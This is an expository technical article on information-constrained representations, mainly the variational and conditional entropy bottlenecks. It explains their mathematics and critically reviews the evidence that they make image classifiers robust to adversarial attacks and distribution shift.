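# Information-Constrained Representations: Effects on Robustness and Downstream Performance

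## Information, noise and robustness: the concepts needed

An information-constrained representation is an internal code of a neural network that can carry only a limited amount of information about the network's input. The idea comes from data compression. An uncompressed colour photograph at the size most image classifiers take needs about 1.2 million bits, many of which describe details such as grass, lighting and the texture of fur. Naming one of a thousand equally common categories takes about ten bits, so a network that only has to name the category could discard nearly everything else. Since 2016, some researchers have argued that networks that discard this extra information are more resistant to deliberate attacks, handle unfamiliar photographs better, and produce codes that are more useful for later tasks. Those claims are still disputed, and the dispute depends on how a few terms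 are defined.

### Codes and the information in them

A classifier can be divided into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an input X, such as an image, and computes a representation Z, a list of numbers also called the code. The decoder, often a single linear layer, predicts the target Y (the label) from Z alone. A deterministic encoder maps each input to exactly one code, while a stochastic encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes, written p(z|x), and samples one code from it. This distribution is usually a Gaussian, and the network computes its centre, and sometimes its spread, from the input.

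Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the input:

I(X;Z) = average of log [ p(z|x) / p(z) ]

Here p(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the average is over inputs and their sampled codes. If a code is much more probable for a given image than for images in general, seeing the code narrows down which image produced it. Information is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) interpret information about Gaussian variables geometrically. Three bits of information about such a variable shrink the region where it probably lies to an eighth of its former size.

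Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, set out the properties of mutual information that matter most here. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It does not change under invertible transformations, so rescaling or reversibly scrambling a code leaves I(X;Z) the same. Processing also cannot increase it. Since Z comes from X alone, I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y).

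### The information bottleneck objective

A compressed summary is only good or bad relative to some purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, made the purpose explicit by adding a second variable that defines relevance. For a speech recording it might be the transcript, or it might be the speaker's identity, and the two choices call for different summaries of the same sound. Given that variable Y, they look for the encoder p(z|x) that minimizes

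I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y)

The objective penalizes I(X;Z), the average number of bits the code keeps about the input, and rewards I(Z;Y), the average number it keeps about the target. The multiplier β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best encoder sends every input to the same code, and as β grows without bound the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Most of the neural-network literature instead attaches the multiplier to the compression term. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) maximize I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z), so a large β means heavy compression, whereas for Tishby and colleagues it means almost none. From here on, β always multiplies the compression term. Alemi and colleagues' method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), makes the objective trainable by replacing the unknown p(z) with a fixed reference distribution,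 which gives an upper bound on the compression term.

The ideal result is what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. A code is sufficient if the input has nothing further to add about Y once the code is known, and minimal if every other sufficient code contains at least as much. How far a real code falls short of minimal follows from a simple identity, valid because Z depends on the label only through the input:

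I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

With ten equally frequent classes, a code that identifies the class perfectly needs log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it carries 20 bits, the other 16.7 are residual information, I(X;Z|Y), which describes the particular image within its class. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), penalizes only this residual information.

### A single noisy dimension

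The Gaussian case makes these quantities concrete. Let the code be one number, Z = S + N. The signal S is what the encoder computes from the image, and it varies from image to image. The noise N is a fresh Gaussian draw, independent of the image. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½·log2(2πe·v). Before anyone knows the image, Z has the variance of signal and noise together; afterwards only the noise variance is left. Subtracting the two entropies gives

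I(X;Z) = ½·log2(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

A ratio of 3 gives ½·log2 4 = 1 bit, a ratio of 15 gives ½·log2 16 = 2 bits, and 3 bits require a ratio of 63. Each further bit requires roughly a fourfold increase in signal variance or a fourfold cut in noise variance. Guo, Shamai and Verdú connect the same ratio to reconstruction in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. The best estimate of S from Z has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + ratio) times the signal variance, so the error is a quarter of the signal variance at 1 bit and a sixteenth at 2 bits.

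The formula assumes a Gaussian signal, which a trained network may not produce. A Gaussian carries the most information of any signal with the same variance, so the formula gives an upper bound for other distributions. For example, a signal that takes only the values +1 and −1 carries at most one bit, however small the noise. Information adds up across independent dimensions, so a code of 256 independent dimensions, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, carries under 0.07 bits per dimension and about 17.6 bits in total.

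When input and target are jointly Gaussian, the bottleneck problem also has an exact solution, a noisy linear projection of the input. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, write this solution in terms of independent directions of the input, each with its own correlation ρ to the target. The code keeps a direction only if β, the weight on the compression term, is below ρ². The direction's signal-to-noise ratio is then (ρ²/β − 1)/(1 − ρ²).

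Suppose two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 0.1 the code keeps both, giving about 2.6 bits to the strong direction and 0.8 to the weak one. At β = 0.4 the strong direction gets only 1.3 bits, and the code drops the weak one, losing the 0.13 bits it had contributed about the target. Compression thus removes useful as well as useless information, starting with whatever predicts the target least well per bit.

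The rule for which directions to keep does not depend on their amplitude in the original input. As compression increases, the encoder drops a bold pixel pattern that correlates at 0.5 with the label before a faint one that correlates at 0.9, and it amplifies the faint one. This weakens the case that compression brings robustness, because an attacker limited to small changes can easily overwrite a faint pattern.

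### Why a deterministic code will not do

As the noise variance in the formula shrinks to zero, the information grows without limit. An ordinary network has no noise, so it is in this limit. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove a general version in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If the input has a continuous distribution and the activation function is, for instance, a sigmoid, a hyperbolic tangent or a leaky ReLU, then I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. This is possible because a real number has infinitely many digits, so such a network can encode the whole input in distant decimal places. Since nearly all weight settings have the same infinite penalty, the objective cannot rank them.

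One might reply that images on a computer are discrete, and training sets finite. The information is then finite but nearly useless for training. For a set of 50,000 distinct images it equals log2 50,000, or 15.6 bits, as long as no two images receive exactly the same code. It changes only when two codes merge or separate, so the penalty is a staircase with flat steps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training by gradient descent gets no direction from it. (Networks with plain ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs, can escape the infinite case but run into this staircase instead.)

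The same problem affects attempts to measure I(X;Z) in ordinary networks. Several papers sorted each neuron's output into bins and reported the information in the binned values. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the true quantity in those networks was either constant or infinite, regardless of how the binned estimates changed during training. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the binned estimates measured how tightly the codes of same-class inputs cluster, which may be worth knowing but is not mutual information.

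Adding noise to the code fixes both defects. With Gaussian noise in Z, the information is finite for any code of limited variance, and it changes smoothly with the weights. Noise also makes the information depend on the distances between codes. Shrinking a deterministic code a thousandfold loses no information, but shrinking the signal far below a fixed noise level loses nearly all of it. Codes must therefore be further apart than the width of the noise to remain distinguishable.

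### Noise, penalty, dimensions and discreteness

Information constraints need noise to be well defined, so experiments tend to involve several changes at once, and a reader can easily attribute the results to the wrong one.

Adding noise limits information only when something else fixes the scale of the signal and the noise. Otherwise, the encoder can enlarge its signal or reduce its noise, and training can restore any ratio between them. Alemi and colleagues saw the learned noise in their model shrink as β went to zero, until the network was nearly deterministic. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a design that fixes the variance of each code dimension at 1 and the noise variance at a chosen value below 1. By the Gaussian formula, a noise variance of ¼ then allows 1 bit per dimension, with no penalty weight to tune.

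An information penalty, by contrast, is a term in the training loss. It doesn't set how many bits each dimension carries, so one dimension may end up with 5 bits and its neighbour with none. A larger β lowers the total. This is the only one of the four changes that penalizes information directly. Amjad and Geiger suspected that it gets too much of the credit for the reported successes of bottleneck training, which they attributed to the noise, to including the final decision rule in the objective, and to replacing mutual information with better-behaved cost functions.

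Choosing a narrow layer in advance reduces the number of dimensions but does not by itself limit information. A deterministic code with one continuous dimension can hold unlimited information, while the 256-dimensional noisy code with which Alemi and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits carried somewhere between 10 and 100 bits. In the Gaussian problem, the information limit does determine the number of dimensions. Galstyan and colleagues show that the best code gains dimensions one at a time as the permitted information rises.

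Sparse codes, in which most entries are zero, are not necessarily low in information either. If 10 of 1,000 entries are active, the choice of which 10 can convey about 78 bits, before counting the values of the active entries. Discrete codes do have a hard limit. A code drawn from 1,024 possible codewords carries at most 10 bits, even with no noise. Because of the staircase described above, discrete codes need some workaround before gradient descent can train them.

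### How researchers measure robustness and usefulness

**Adversarial robustness** is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, to cause errors. The limit is usually set on a norm of the difference between the altered and original images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common L∞ limit is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of an image by about 3% of the brightness range, an L2 change of 1.74. A common L2 limit on the same images is 0.5, which rules out that change but allows a single value to change by half the brightness range. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

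The attacks differ mainly in how hard they search. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, give the standard definitions of the gradient attacks:

- The one-step gradient attack, or fast gradient sign attack, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε·sign(gradient).
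- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and repeats smaller steps of the same kind. After each step it moves the image back inside the limit if it has strayed out. Runs from several random starts, called restarts, make it stronger.
- AutoAttack combines several attacks, among them versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them.

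Robustness measured with an attack is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might find an error that this one missed. The gap can be large under gradient obfuscation, when a model's gradients don't help the attack find inputs that cause errors, even though such inputs exist.

**Natural distribution shift** is any difference between training and test data that no attacker designed. Researchers usually measure robustness to it by taking a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and testing it on other images of the same kinds of object.

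| Benchmark | Test images | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five strengths | Synthetic: software applies every corruption, including snow, frost and fog |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that a standard classifier got wrong | Real photographs, selected for difficulty |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories | Real change of style and material |
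| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure | Real, and meant to be as small as possible |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds | Real photographs, deliberately staged |

ImageNet-C fits poorly with these other benchmarks because its corruptions are closer to random noise injection than to a change of camera or city. A model trained with noise might do well on it because of that similarity alone.

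**Downstream performance** is how well a representation works for tasks that come after its training. In linear evaluation, researchers freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its codes, which tests whether the relevant distinctions are present and easy to extract. Tests with few labels train that classifier, or the whole network, on a small fraction of the labelled examples, often 1% or 10%. Transfer tests use other tasks or datasets, such as identifying bird species after training on general photographs. A network can do well on its original task and badly on transfer because the later task may depend on details that the original labels did not require.

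### The argument under test

Alemi and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect robustness from a bottleneck. A stochastic encoder maps each image to a cloud of codes, so a small, idiosyncratic change to the image has trouble getting through to the decoder. Spelled out and extended to later tasks, the case for information-constrained representations rests on three premises:

1. Detail in the input that is irrelevant to the target causes the failures under attack and under natural shift.
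2. The information penalty removes that detail from the representation.
3. What remains in the representation suffices for later tasks.

The premise about the cause of failures is an empirical claim about networks and data. It holds if models fail because they respond to chance features of the training images. But some features that mislead a classifier may be statistically relevant, like the faint pattern with correlation 0.9 in the Gaussian example. A bottleneck keeps such a pattern, and an attacker can exploit it.

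Penalizing mutual information does not guarantee robustness, because mutual information is an average over the data distribution, while an attacker looks for the worst point just outside it. For example, an encoder with unit noise whose signal is −√3 for one class and +√3 for the other carries less than 1 bit, which is about as compressed as a useful two-class code can be. But this low mutual information does not limit how abruptly the signal jumps between those values in the space between the classes. If the jump lies very close to the training images, a tiny change to the input flips the answer.

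Amjad and Geiger construct such a case for deterministic networks whose inputs have two features. One network thresholds the sum of the features, and another thresholds only the second feature, which separates the classes by a wide margin. The information bottleneck objective gives both networks the same score, although a little noise in the input causes errors in the first but not the second. They add that noise in the code can break such ties in favour of well-separated classes, depending on the kind of noise and where it enters. If the method works this way in practice, the benefit comes at least partly from the noise, and a network with noise but no penalty might share it.

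A representation Z is sufficient for a later target Y′ if I(X;Y′|Z) = 0, meaning that the input X provides no information about Y′ beyond what Z already contains. Z cannot carry more information about Y′ than it carries about X. A representation compressed to the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten classes therefore cannot reliably identify a hundred equally common classes, which requires 6.6 bits. Whether milder compression does harm depends on how much the original and later targets overlap, and must be tested experimentally.

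In such experiments, a poor result under strong compression may come from the training procedure rather than a lack of room in the code. Tavakoli and Bose trained an encoder on four small image datasets with no information penalty, froze it, and then fitted a small compressor and decoder for each of eight compression levels. Averaged over those levels and ten random seeds, this method reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for VIB networks trained end to end. Most of the difference came at strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed. A collapsed VIB model is therefore weak evidence about what a code of that many bits could have held. Tavakoli and Bose measured ordinary accuracy and calibration, without attacks, so they did not test robustness.

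## The variational information bottleneck on MNIST and ImageNet, 2016

Alemi and colleagues at Google made the first major claim that an information penalty makes a network harder to fool. They derived a bound on the information bottleneck objective that gradient descent can minimize as a loss. They reported that it beat other kinds of regularization (methods that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set) on both clean and attacked images. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) cites the robustness of such models as part of the case for a tighter version of this bound.

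### Deriving the loss

The objective I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z) involves two distributions that are intractable for a deep network: p(y|z), the probability of each label given a code, and p(z), the distribution of codes over all images. Computing either one requires averaging the encoder's output over every possible image. Alemi and colleagues replace both with simpler distributions, chosen so that the resulting quantity never exceeds the true objective.

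The prediction term can be written as

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z)

where H(Y), the entropy of the labels, does not depend on the network. The decoder's own prediction, q(y|z), takes the place of p(y|z). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is never negative. Hence the average of log q(y|z) cannot exceed the average of log p(y|z), and

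I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The last term is the negative cross-entropy loss. For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so if a decoder's average cross-entropy is 0.05 nats, the code must contain at least 2.25 nats, or 3.25 bits, of information about the label.

In the compression term, a fixed reference distribution r(z) takes the place of p(z). Here the unknown distribution sits in the denominator, so the same argument gives an overestimate:

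I(X;Z) ≤ average of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ]

The overestimate is exactly the KL divergence from p(z) to r(z). Alemi and colleagues use a standard Gaussian as the reference, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, for all images and all classes alike. If the encoder gives an image a Gaussian code with independent dimensions, means μ and standard deviations σ, the penalty has a closed form, which also appears in *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025):

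KL = ½ · sum over dimensions of (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero only when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. The code distribution is then the same as for any other image, so the code carries no information about the image.

The bound can be tight or loose. Suppose that, in one dimension, the means have a Gaussian distribution with variance ¾ across images and the noise variance is ¼. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 3, and the true information and the average penalty are both 1 bit. Doubling every code leaves the ratio and the information unchanged but raises the penalty to 2.16 bits. VIB therefore penalizes the scale of the code as well as its information, which stops the encoder from reducing the effect of the noise by enlarging its signal.

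Putting the two bounds together and dropping the constant H(Y) gives the loss for one training image:

loss = −log q(y|z) + β · KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ]

The code z is drawn at random, so it has no derivative with respect to the encoder's weights. Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) gives the standard solution, the reparameterization trick. The program draws ε from a standard Gaussian, which does not depend on the weights, and computes z = μ + σ·ε. For a given ε, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so gradients can pass through it.

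During training, one draw of ε per image gives an unbiased gradient. At test time, Alemi and colleagues either drew one code or averaged the decoder's predicted probabilities over 12 codes. They used 12 for the attack experiments so that the attacker would get consistent gradients and not succeed through one unlucky draw. As a check, they also ran a "mean mode", in which σ is 0 and the decoder receives μ.

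### Clean accuracy on MNIST

MNIST contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and produced 256 means and 256 standard deviations. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The noise started very small, with σ around 0.007, so the network must have learned any substantial noise in the final code.

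Alemi and colleagues took their baseline network from *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra et al., 2017). They compared VIB with three other regularizers: dropout, which switches off random units during training; label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others; and the confidence penalty, which raises the loss when predictions are more certain.

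| Method | Test error in the VIB comparison | Test error published by the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| No added regularization | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

On 10,000 test images, VIB made 113 errors, compared with 138 for the baseline and 117 for the best published result from another method. The four-image lead over that result means little, because the error count for the confidence penalty differed by 19 between the two sets of runs, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to slightly different hyperparameters. They presented VIB as a decent regularizer when used alone, not as the best one.

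With a very small β, the noise shrank and the network overfitted. Test error was lowest with β between 0.001 and 0.01. Above about 0.01, the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the code holding less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

But discarding the label at that setting does not minimize the exact objective. A code that carries only the label adds β × 2.3 nats to the objective and removes 2.3 nats of prediction loss, so it lowers the total for any β below 1. A loose bound or training difficulties more likely caused such an early collapse. A version of the model with a two-dimensional code did not collapse at β = 0.1, where its error was 3.44% when averaged over 12 draws and 4.32% with one. At β = 1 these figures rose to 33.82% and 62.81%.

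In plots of the two-dimensional codes at β = 0.1, the distributions for different images of the same digit overlapped heavily, while most digits stayed distinguishable. The network could still identify a 7 from its code, but the code had lost the details that distinguish one 7 from another, which an information bottleneck is meant to discard.

### Attacks on the MNIST models

The main attack came from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For an image x and a target class t, it searches for an altered image x′ that minimizes

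‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

Here f(x′) is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of t, or zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to keeping the change to the image small. A change of variables keeps every pixel within the allowed brightness range. Unlike the PGD attacks described earlier, this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change to the image.

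Alemi and colleagues first used this attack to try to make networks classify ten images of zeros as ones, choosing these digits because they look so different. Small changes succeeded against the deterministic networks. Against VIB with a fairly large β, the search often ran out of iterations without success, and when it succeeded, the changes were larger and concentrated in fewer pixels.

On the first 1,000 test images, the same attack reduced the deterministic and dropout models to 0% accuracy, whether it aimed for a random wrong class or any wrong class. VIB models kept significantly more accuracy over a broad range of β. All the models scored above 98.4% on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy do not explain the gap.

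The methods ranked similarly under the one-step gradient attack. When each pixel could change by 0.35, the deterministic network kept about 5% accuracy and the dropout network about 16%. At 0.5, these fell to about 1% and 5%. VIB did better than either, and its advantage grew with β. Alemi and colleagues plotted the VIB results as multiples of these baselines, so even a tenfold improvement on 1% means only 10% accuracy.

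### The noisy-code explanation

Alemi and colleagues' informal explanation is that small changes to an image get lost in a noisy code. For example, suppose a code dimension has a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and a change to the image moves its mean by 0.05. The shift is a tenth of the noise, so the output of a decoder that has learned to tolerate the noise would hardly change. The penalty strengthens this effect because it increases as codes move apart, so training favors separating them only for differences that help predict the label.

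This works well for accidental changes, but an attacker can coordinate changes across dimensions. If the attacker moves the means of all 256 dimensions by a tenth of a standard deviation each, the combined shift is √256 × 0.1 = 1.6 standard deviations along one direction. A linear decoder that weights that direction heavily may well change its prediction. Whether an attacker can produce such a shift depends on how sharply the encoder's means change with the pixels, and the VIB loss does not limit this away from the training images.

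Two of the MNIST results also fit the explanation poorly. The first is that switching off the noise at test time made no noticeable difference to the attack results. In mean mode each image has exactly one code, so noise cannot be what blocks the attacker's change. Any protection must lie in the means and decoder weights that the network learned while training with noise. (In their later experiments, Korshunova and colleagues did find differences between the two modes.)

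VIB models remained surprisingly robust to the Carlini and Wagner attack as β, the weight on the information penalty, approached zero. At β = 10⁻¹¹ they were indistinguishable from models with β = 0. The penalty can't be responsible for a benefit that appears when its weight is zero. Alemi and colleagues point instead to a theoretical result that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones, and show that averaging over Gaussian noise makes their decoder approximately quadratic. But the quadratic term is proportional to the noise variance, which they also report shrinking towards zero as β does, so this explanation is weakest for the models with β near zero that it is meant to explain. Another possibility is that the attack did a poor job of searching for adversarial examples.

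### ImageNet and the soccer ball

For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a bottleneck on features from a publicly available, pretrained Inception-ResNet v2, a large image classifier. They ran every training image through the classifier once, stored the 1,536 numbers from its second-to-last layer, and rescaled them to have unit variance and no correlations. On these features they trained two layers of 1,024 units, a noisy code of 1,024 dimensions, and a linear decoder. Nearly all the processing between the pixels and the label thus took place in a deterministic network trained without an information penalty.

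The deterministic comparison model had the same added layers, but with an ordinary linear layer in place of the noisy code. It reached 78.75% accuracy on clean validation images, compared with 78.87% for the noisy model with β = 0, whose code held an estimated 10,000 bits or more. With β = 0.01, the estimate fell to about 45 bits and accuracy rose to 80.12%, just below the original network's 80.4%. In this comparison, most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the penalty rather than the noise layer. The gain only recovered accuracy lost when the original classification layer was replaced. Alemi and colleagues attribute that loss to too little training or poor settings.

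The experiment again used Carlini and Wagner's attack, this time to try to make each network classify images as "soccer ball". It attacked each network only on the images that network classified correctly among the first 40 in the validation set, so the sets differed slightly between networks. The VIB network's set had 30 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks that reached "soccer ball" | Average L2 change | Average L∞ change |
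|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.4% | All | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| Deterministic layers on stored features | 78.75% | All | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| VIB layers on stored features, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | 17 of 30 | 43.27 | 0.92 |

By the L2 measure, the image changes needed to fool the VIB network were 6.7 times as large as those for the deterministic model and 3.0 times as large as those for the original network. Many were visible, while the changes that fooled the other two were hardly noticeable. Like the deterministic model, the original network has no bottleneck, yet fooling it took changes more than twice as large. The choice of final layers alone can evidently shift this measure by a factor of two, so the ratio of 6.7 overstates the benefit of VIB.

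The 13 attacks that failed to produce the output "soccer ball" still changed the VIB network's output to another wrong class, so its accuracy on the 30 altered images was zero. Alemi and colleagues call the result a form of "partial" robustness, because an attacker could make the network misclassify an image but had trouble controlling which wrong class it produced.

Thirty images are enough to show that the difference in targeted attack success was not due to chance, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 17 successes out of 30 is about 39% to 73%, while 30 out of 30 would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 89%. The experiment used only one target class, so it provides little evidence about the other 998 wrong classes an attacker might choose. It also did not include an attack on the noisy model with β = 0, so it cannot separate the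 effect of the penalty from that of training with noise.

The main weakness is that a failed attack shows only that the search failed, and more images would not have fixed this. The attack has no size limit, so the attacker could replace any starting image with a photograph of a soccer ball. An input that the VIB network classifies as a soccer ball therefore always exists, and in the 13 failures the search did not find one. The average sizes of the changes are likewise only upper limits on what a better search would have needed.

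Alemi and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack code with its original settings, including the maximum number of iterations and the maximum c, which suited ordinary deterministic networks. They did not adapt the attack to VIB's noisy representation or restart it from many random points, and their other attack took only one gradient step. When Korshunova and colleagues later attacked MNIST VIB models with PGD, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random starts increased.

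## The conditional entropy bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2020

The 2016 ImageNet experiment trained only a few layers on stored features. In 2020, two Google researchers trained whole ImageNet classifiers with the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which penalizes only residual information, or what the code reveals about an image beyond its label. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) sets out the objective and the hypothesis behind it. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports the largest experiments.

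### Penalizing only the residual information

VIB's penalty on I(X;Z) works against its own reward for I(Z;Y), because it also covers the 2.3 nats needed to tell ten classes apart. CEB instead maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z|Y), with β = e^(−ρ)

A code that contains only the label now incurs no penalty. The setting ρ can be any real number, and lower values compress more. The weight β is 0.0067 at ρ = 5, 0.05 at ρ = 3 and 1 at ρ = 0.

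The exact CEB objective is the information bottleneck objective with a different multiplier. Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), maximizing the CEB objective is the same as maximizing I(Z;Y) minus β/(1+β) times I(X;Z). Setting ρ = 0 therefore gives I(X;Z) a weight of ½, and ρ = 3 gives it a weight of about 0.047. Any practical advantage over VIB has to come from how the two methods approximate quantities that a network cannot compute.

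For CEB the unknown quantity is p(z|y), the distribution of codes within one class. A learned reference distribution for each class, q(z|y), takes its place:

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ average of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ q(z|y) ]

Alemi and colleagues' VIB compared every code with a single reference distribution, a Gaussian centred at zero. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the codes for all pictures of trousers are centred at the same point, 6 units from zero. VIB's penalty for each picture is then ½·6² = 18 nats, although the label accounts for only 2.3. CEB has a separate reference for each class, so the one for trousers can move to that point and reduce the penalty to zero. This allows classes to lie as far apart as classification requires.

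Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation than VIB. This is true of the bound on the residual information, provided each class could also use VIB's shared reference. But VIB does not try to bound the residual information, and the claim fails for the two complete objectives. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, prove that neither bound is tighter in general. CEB's loosens when the class references fit poorly, and VIB's loosens more when the classifier is imperfect. They conclude that a closer approximation cannot explain CEB's better results. In their view, CEB is either easier to optimize or a good loss function in its own right that needs no justification from information theory.

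### Noise in training, none at test time

Turning an ordinary classifier into a CEB model takes few changes. Let f(x) be the output of the penultimate layer, which in a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image classifier) is a list of 2,048 numbers. During training, the program adds a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each number, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the noisy code z. The program also learns one mean vector μ for each class. Both distributions in the penalty are then Gaussians with unit variance, and the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres:

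loss = −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

For example, a code 2 units from its class mean has a penalty of ½·2² = 2 nats before weighting. At ρ = 3 the weight is 0.05, so the penalty adds about 0.10 nats to the loss, roughly the prediction loss when the correct class has a predicted probability of 90%. At ρ = 0 the weight is 1, so the penalty adds the full 2 nats, about the prediction loss at a probability of 13.5%.

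At test time, the classifier receives f(x) without noise, and the class means are no longer needed. The resulting deterministic network has the same architecture as an ordinary one and takes the same compute to run. The penalty therefore bounds the mutual information of only the noisy code used in training, not the code that an attacker faces. Any protection must come from the weights, as it did when Alemi and colleagues switched off the noise in their MNIST models.

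A variant called the consistent classifier reuses the class means for prediction, in place of the separate linear layer. If all classes are equally common, it predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the code.

### The minimum necessary information

Fischer had a broader claim than robustness to attack. He lists four common failures of neural networks: they are vulnerable to attacks, don't notice unfamiliar inputs, make overconfident predictions, and can memorize random labels. His hypothesis is that all four have a common cause, namely that networks keep too much information about their training data. The target he proposes is a code with the "minimum necessary information":

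I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

Such a code is sufficient for the label and carries no residual information. With ten equally common classes and unambiguous images, all three quantities equal 2.3 nats. Fischer expects a sufficiently powerful network to reach this point at ρ = 0, and it may keep more information at higher values of ρ and less at lower values.

If every image has exactly one label, however, the exact objective does not single out ρ = 0. A code that contains only the label both maximizes I(Z;Y) and reduces the residual information to zero, so it is optimal at every ρ. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky et al., 2019) discusses the corresponding problem for the ordinary bottleneck objective, which cannot recover the full range of trade-offs between compression and prediction in this situation. Any differences between networks trained at different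 ρ likely come from limited capacity, loose bounds and the path gradient descent takes. A given ρ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits.

Fischer's theoretical support is stronger for clean accuracy than for robustness. He cites a bound on the error in measuring information from N training examples. The bound is on the order of 2^I/√N, where I is the measured information in bits. For 50,000 images, this is about 0.04 at 3.3 bits, but about 224 at the 15.6 bits needed to identify every training image, which is too large to be useful. For attacks, he offers an intuition and treats the question as empirical. He argues that the code should scale each feature by its importance for the label, so an attacker would have to change a fragile feature by a larger amount. This may well hold for fragile features that predict the label poorly, but in the Gaussian case described earlier, compression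 has the opposite effect on a faint feature that predicts the label well.

His main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained four deterministic networks, plus four VIB and four CEB networks at each of seven values of ρ, for a total of 60. The codes had four dimensions. According to Fischer's appendix, VIB's shared reference in this experiment was flexible, a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians, so the fixed reference of 2016 cannot explain VIB's results.

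CEB was more accurate than VIB at every ρ. For both methods, robustness to PGD attacks rose as ρ fell. At ρ = 0 the measured information was 2.3 nats, as predicted. Lowering ρ further, to −1, increased robustness slightly but reduced accuracy a lot. The attacks all tried to make the network classify other garments as trousers. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the answer from the correct class to trousers, so other wrong answers were not counted, as with the soccer ball in 2016.

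The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why CEB was more robust than VIB in this experiment, since their codes carried nearly the same measured amount of information at each ρ. Robustness evidently depends also on which information a code keeps. Fischer's criterion is compatible with this result because it also requires the code to contain all the label information, which the VIB code at ρ = 0 did not.

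The results on unfamiliar images are mixed. Each network scored every image, and Fischer set the threshold so that 95% of genuine test images passed. The deterministic network then accepted 59.0% of MNIST digits and 66.8% of upside-down clothing, while CEB at ρ = 0 accepted 0.1% and 0.0%. But VIB at ρ = 4 did at least as well with a much weaker penalty, and Fischer concedes that excess information may not harm detection. Some of the published figures also conflict. For upside-down clothing, CEB's reported area under the ROC curve (which plots genuine images accepted against unfamiliar images accepted) is 90.7%, but a false-positive rate of zero when 95% of genuine images pass implies an area of at least 95%.

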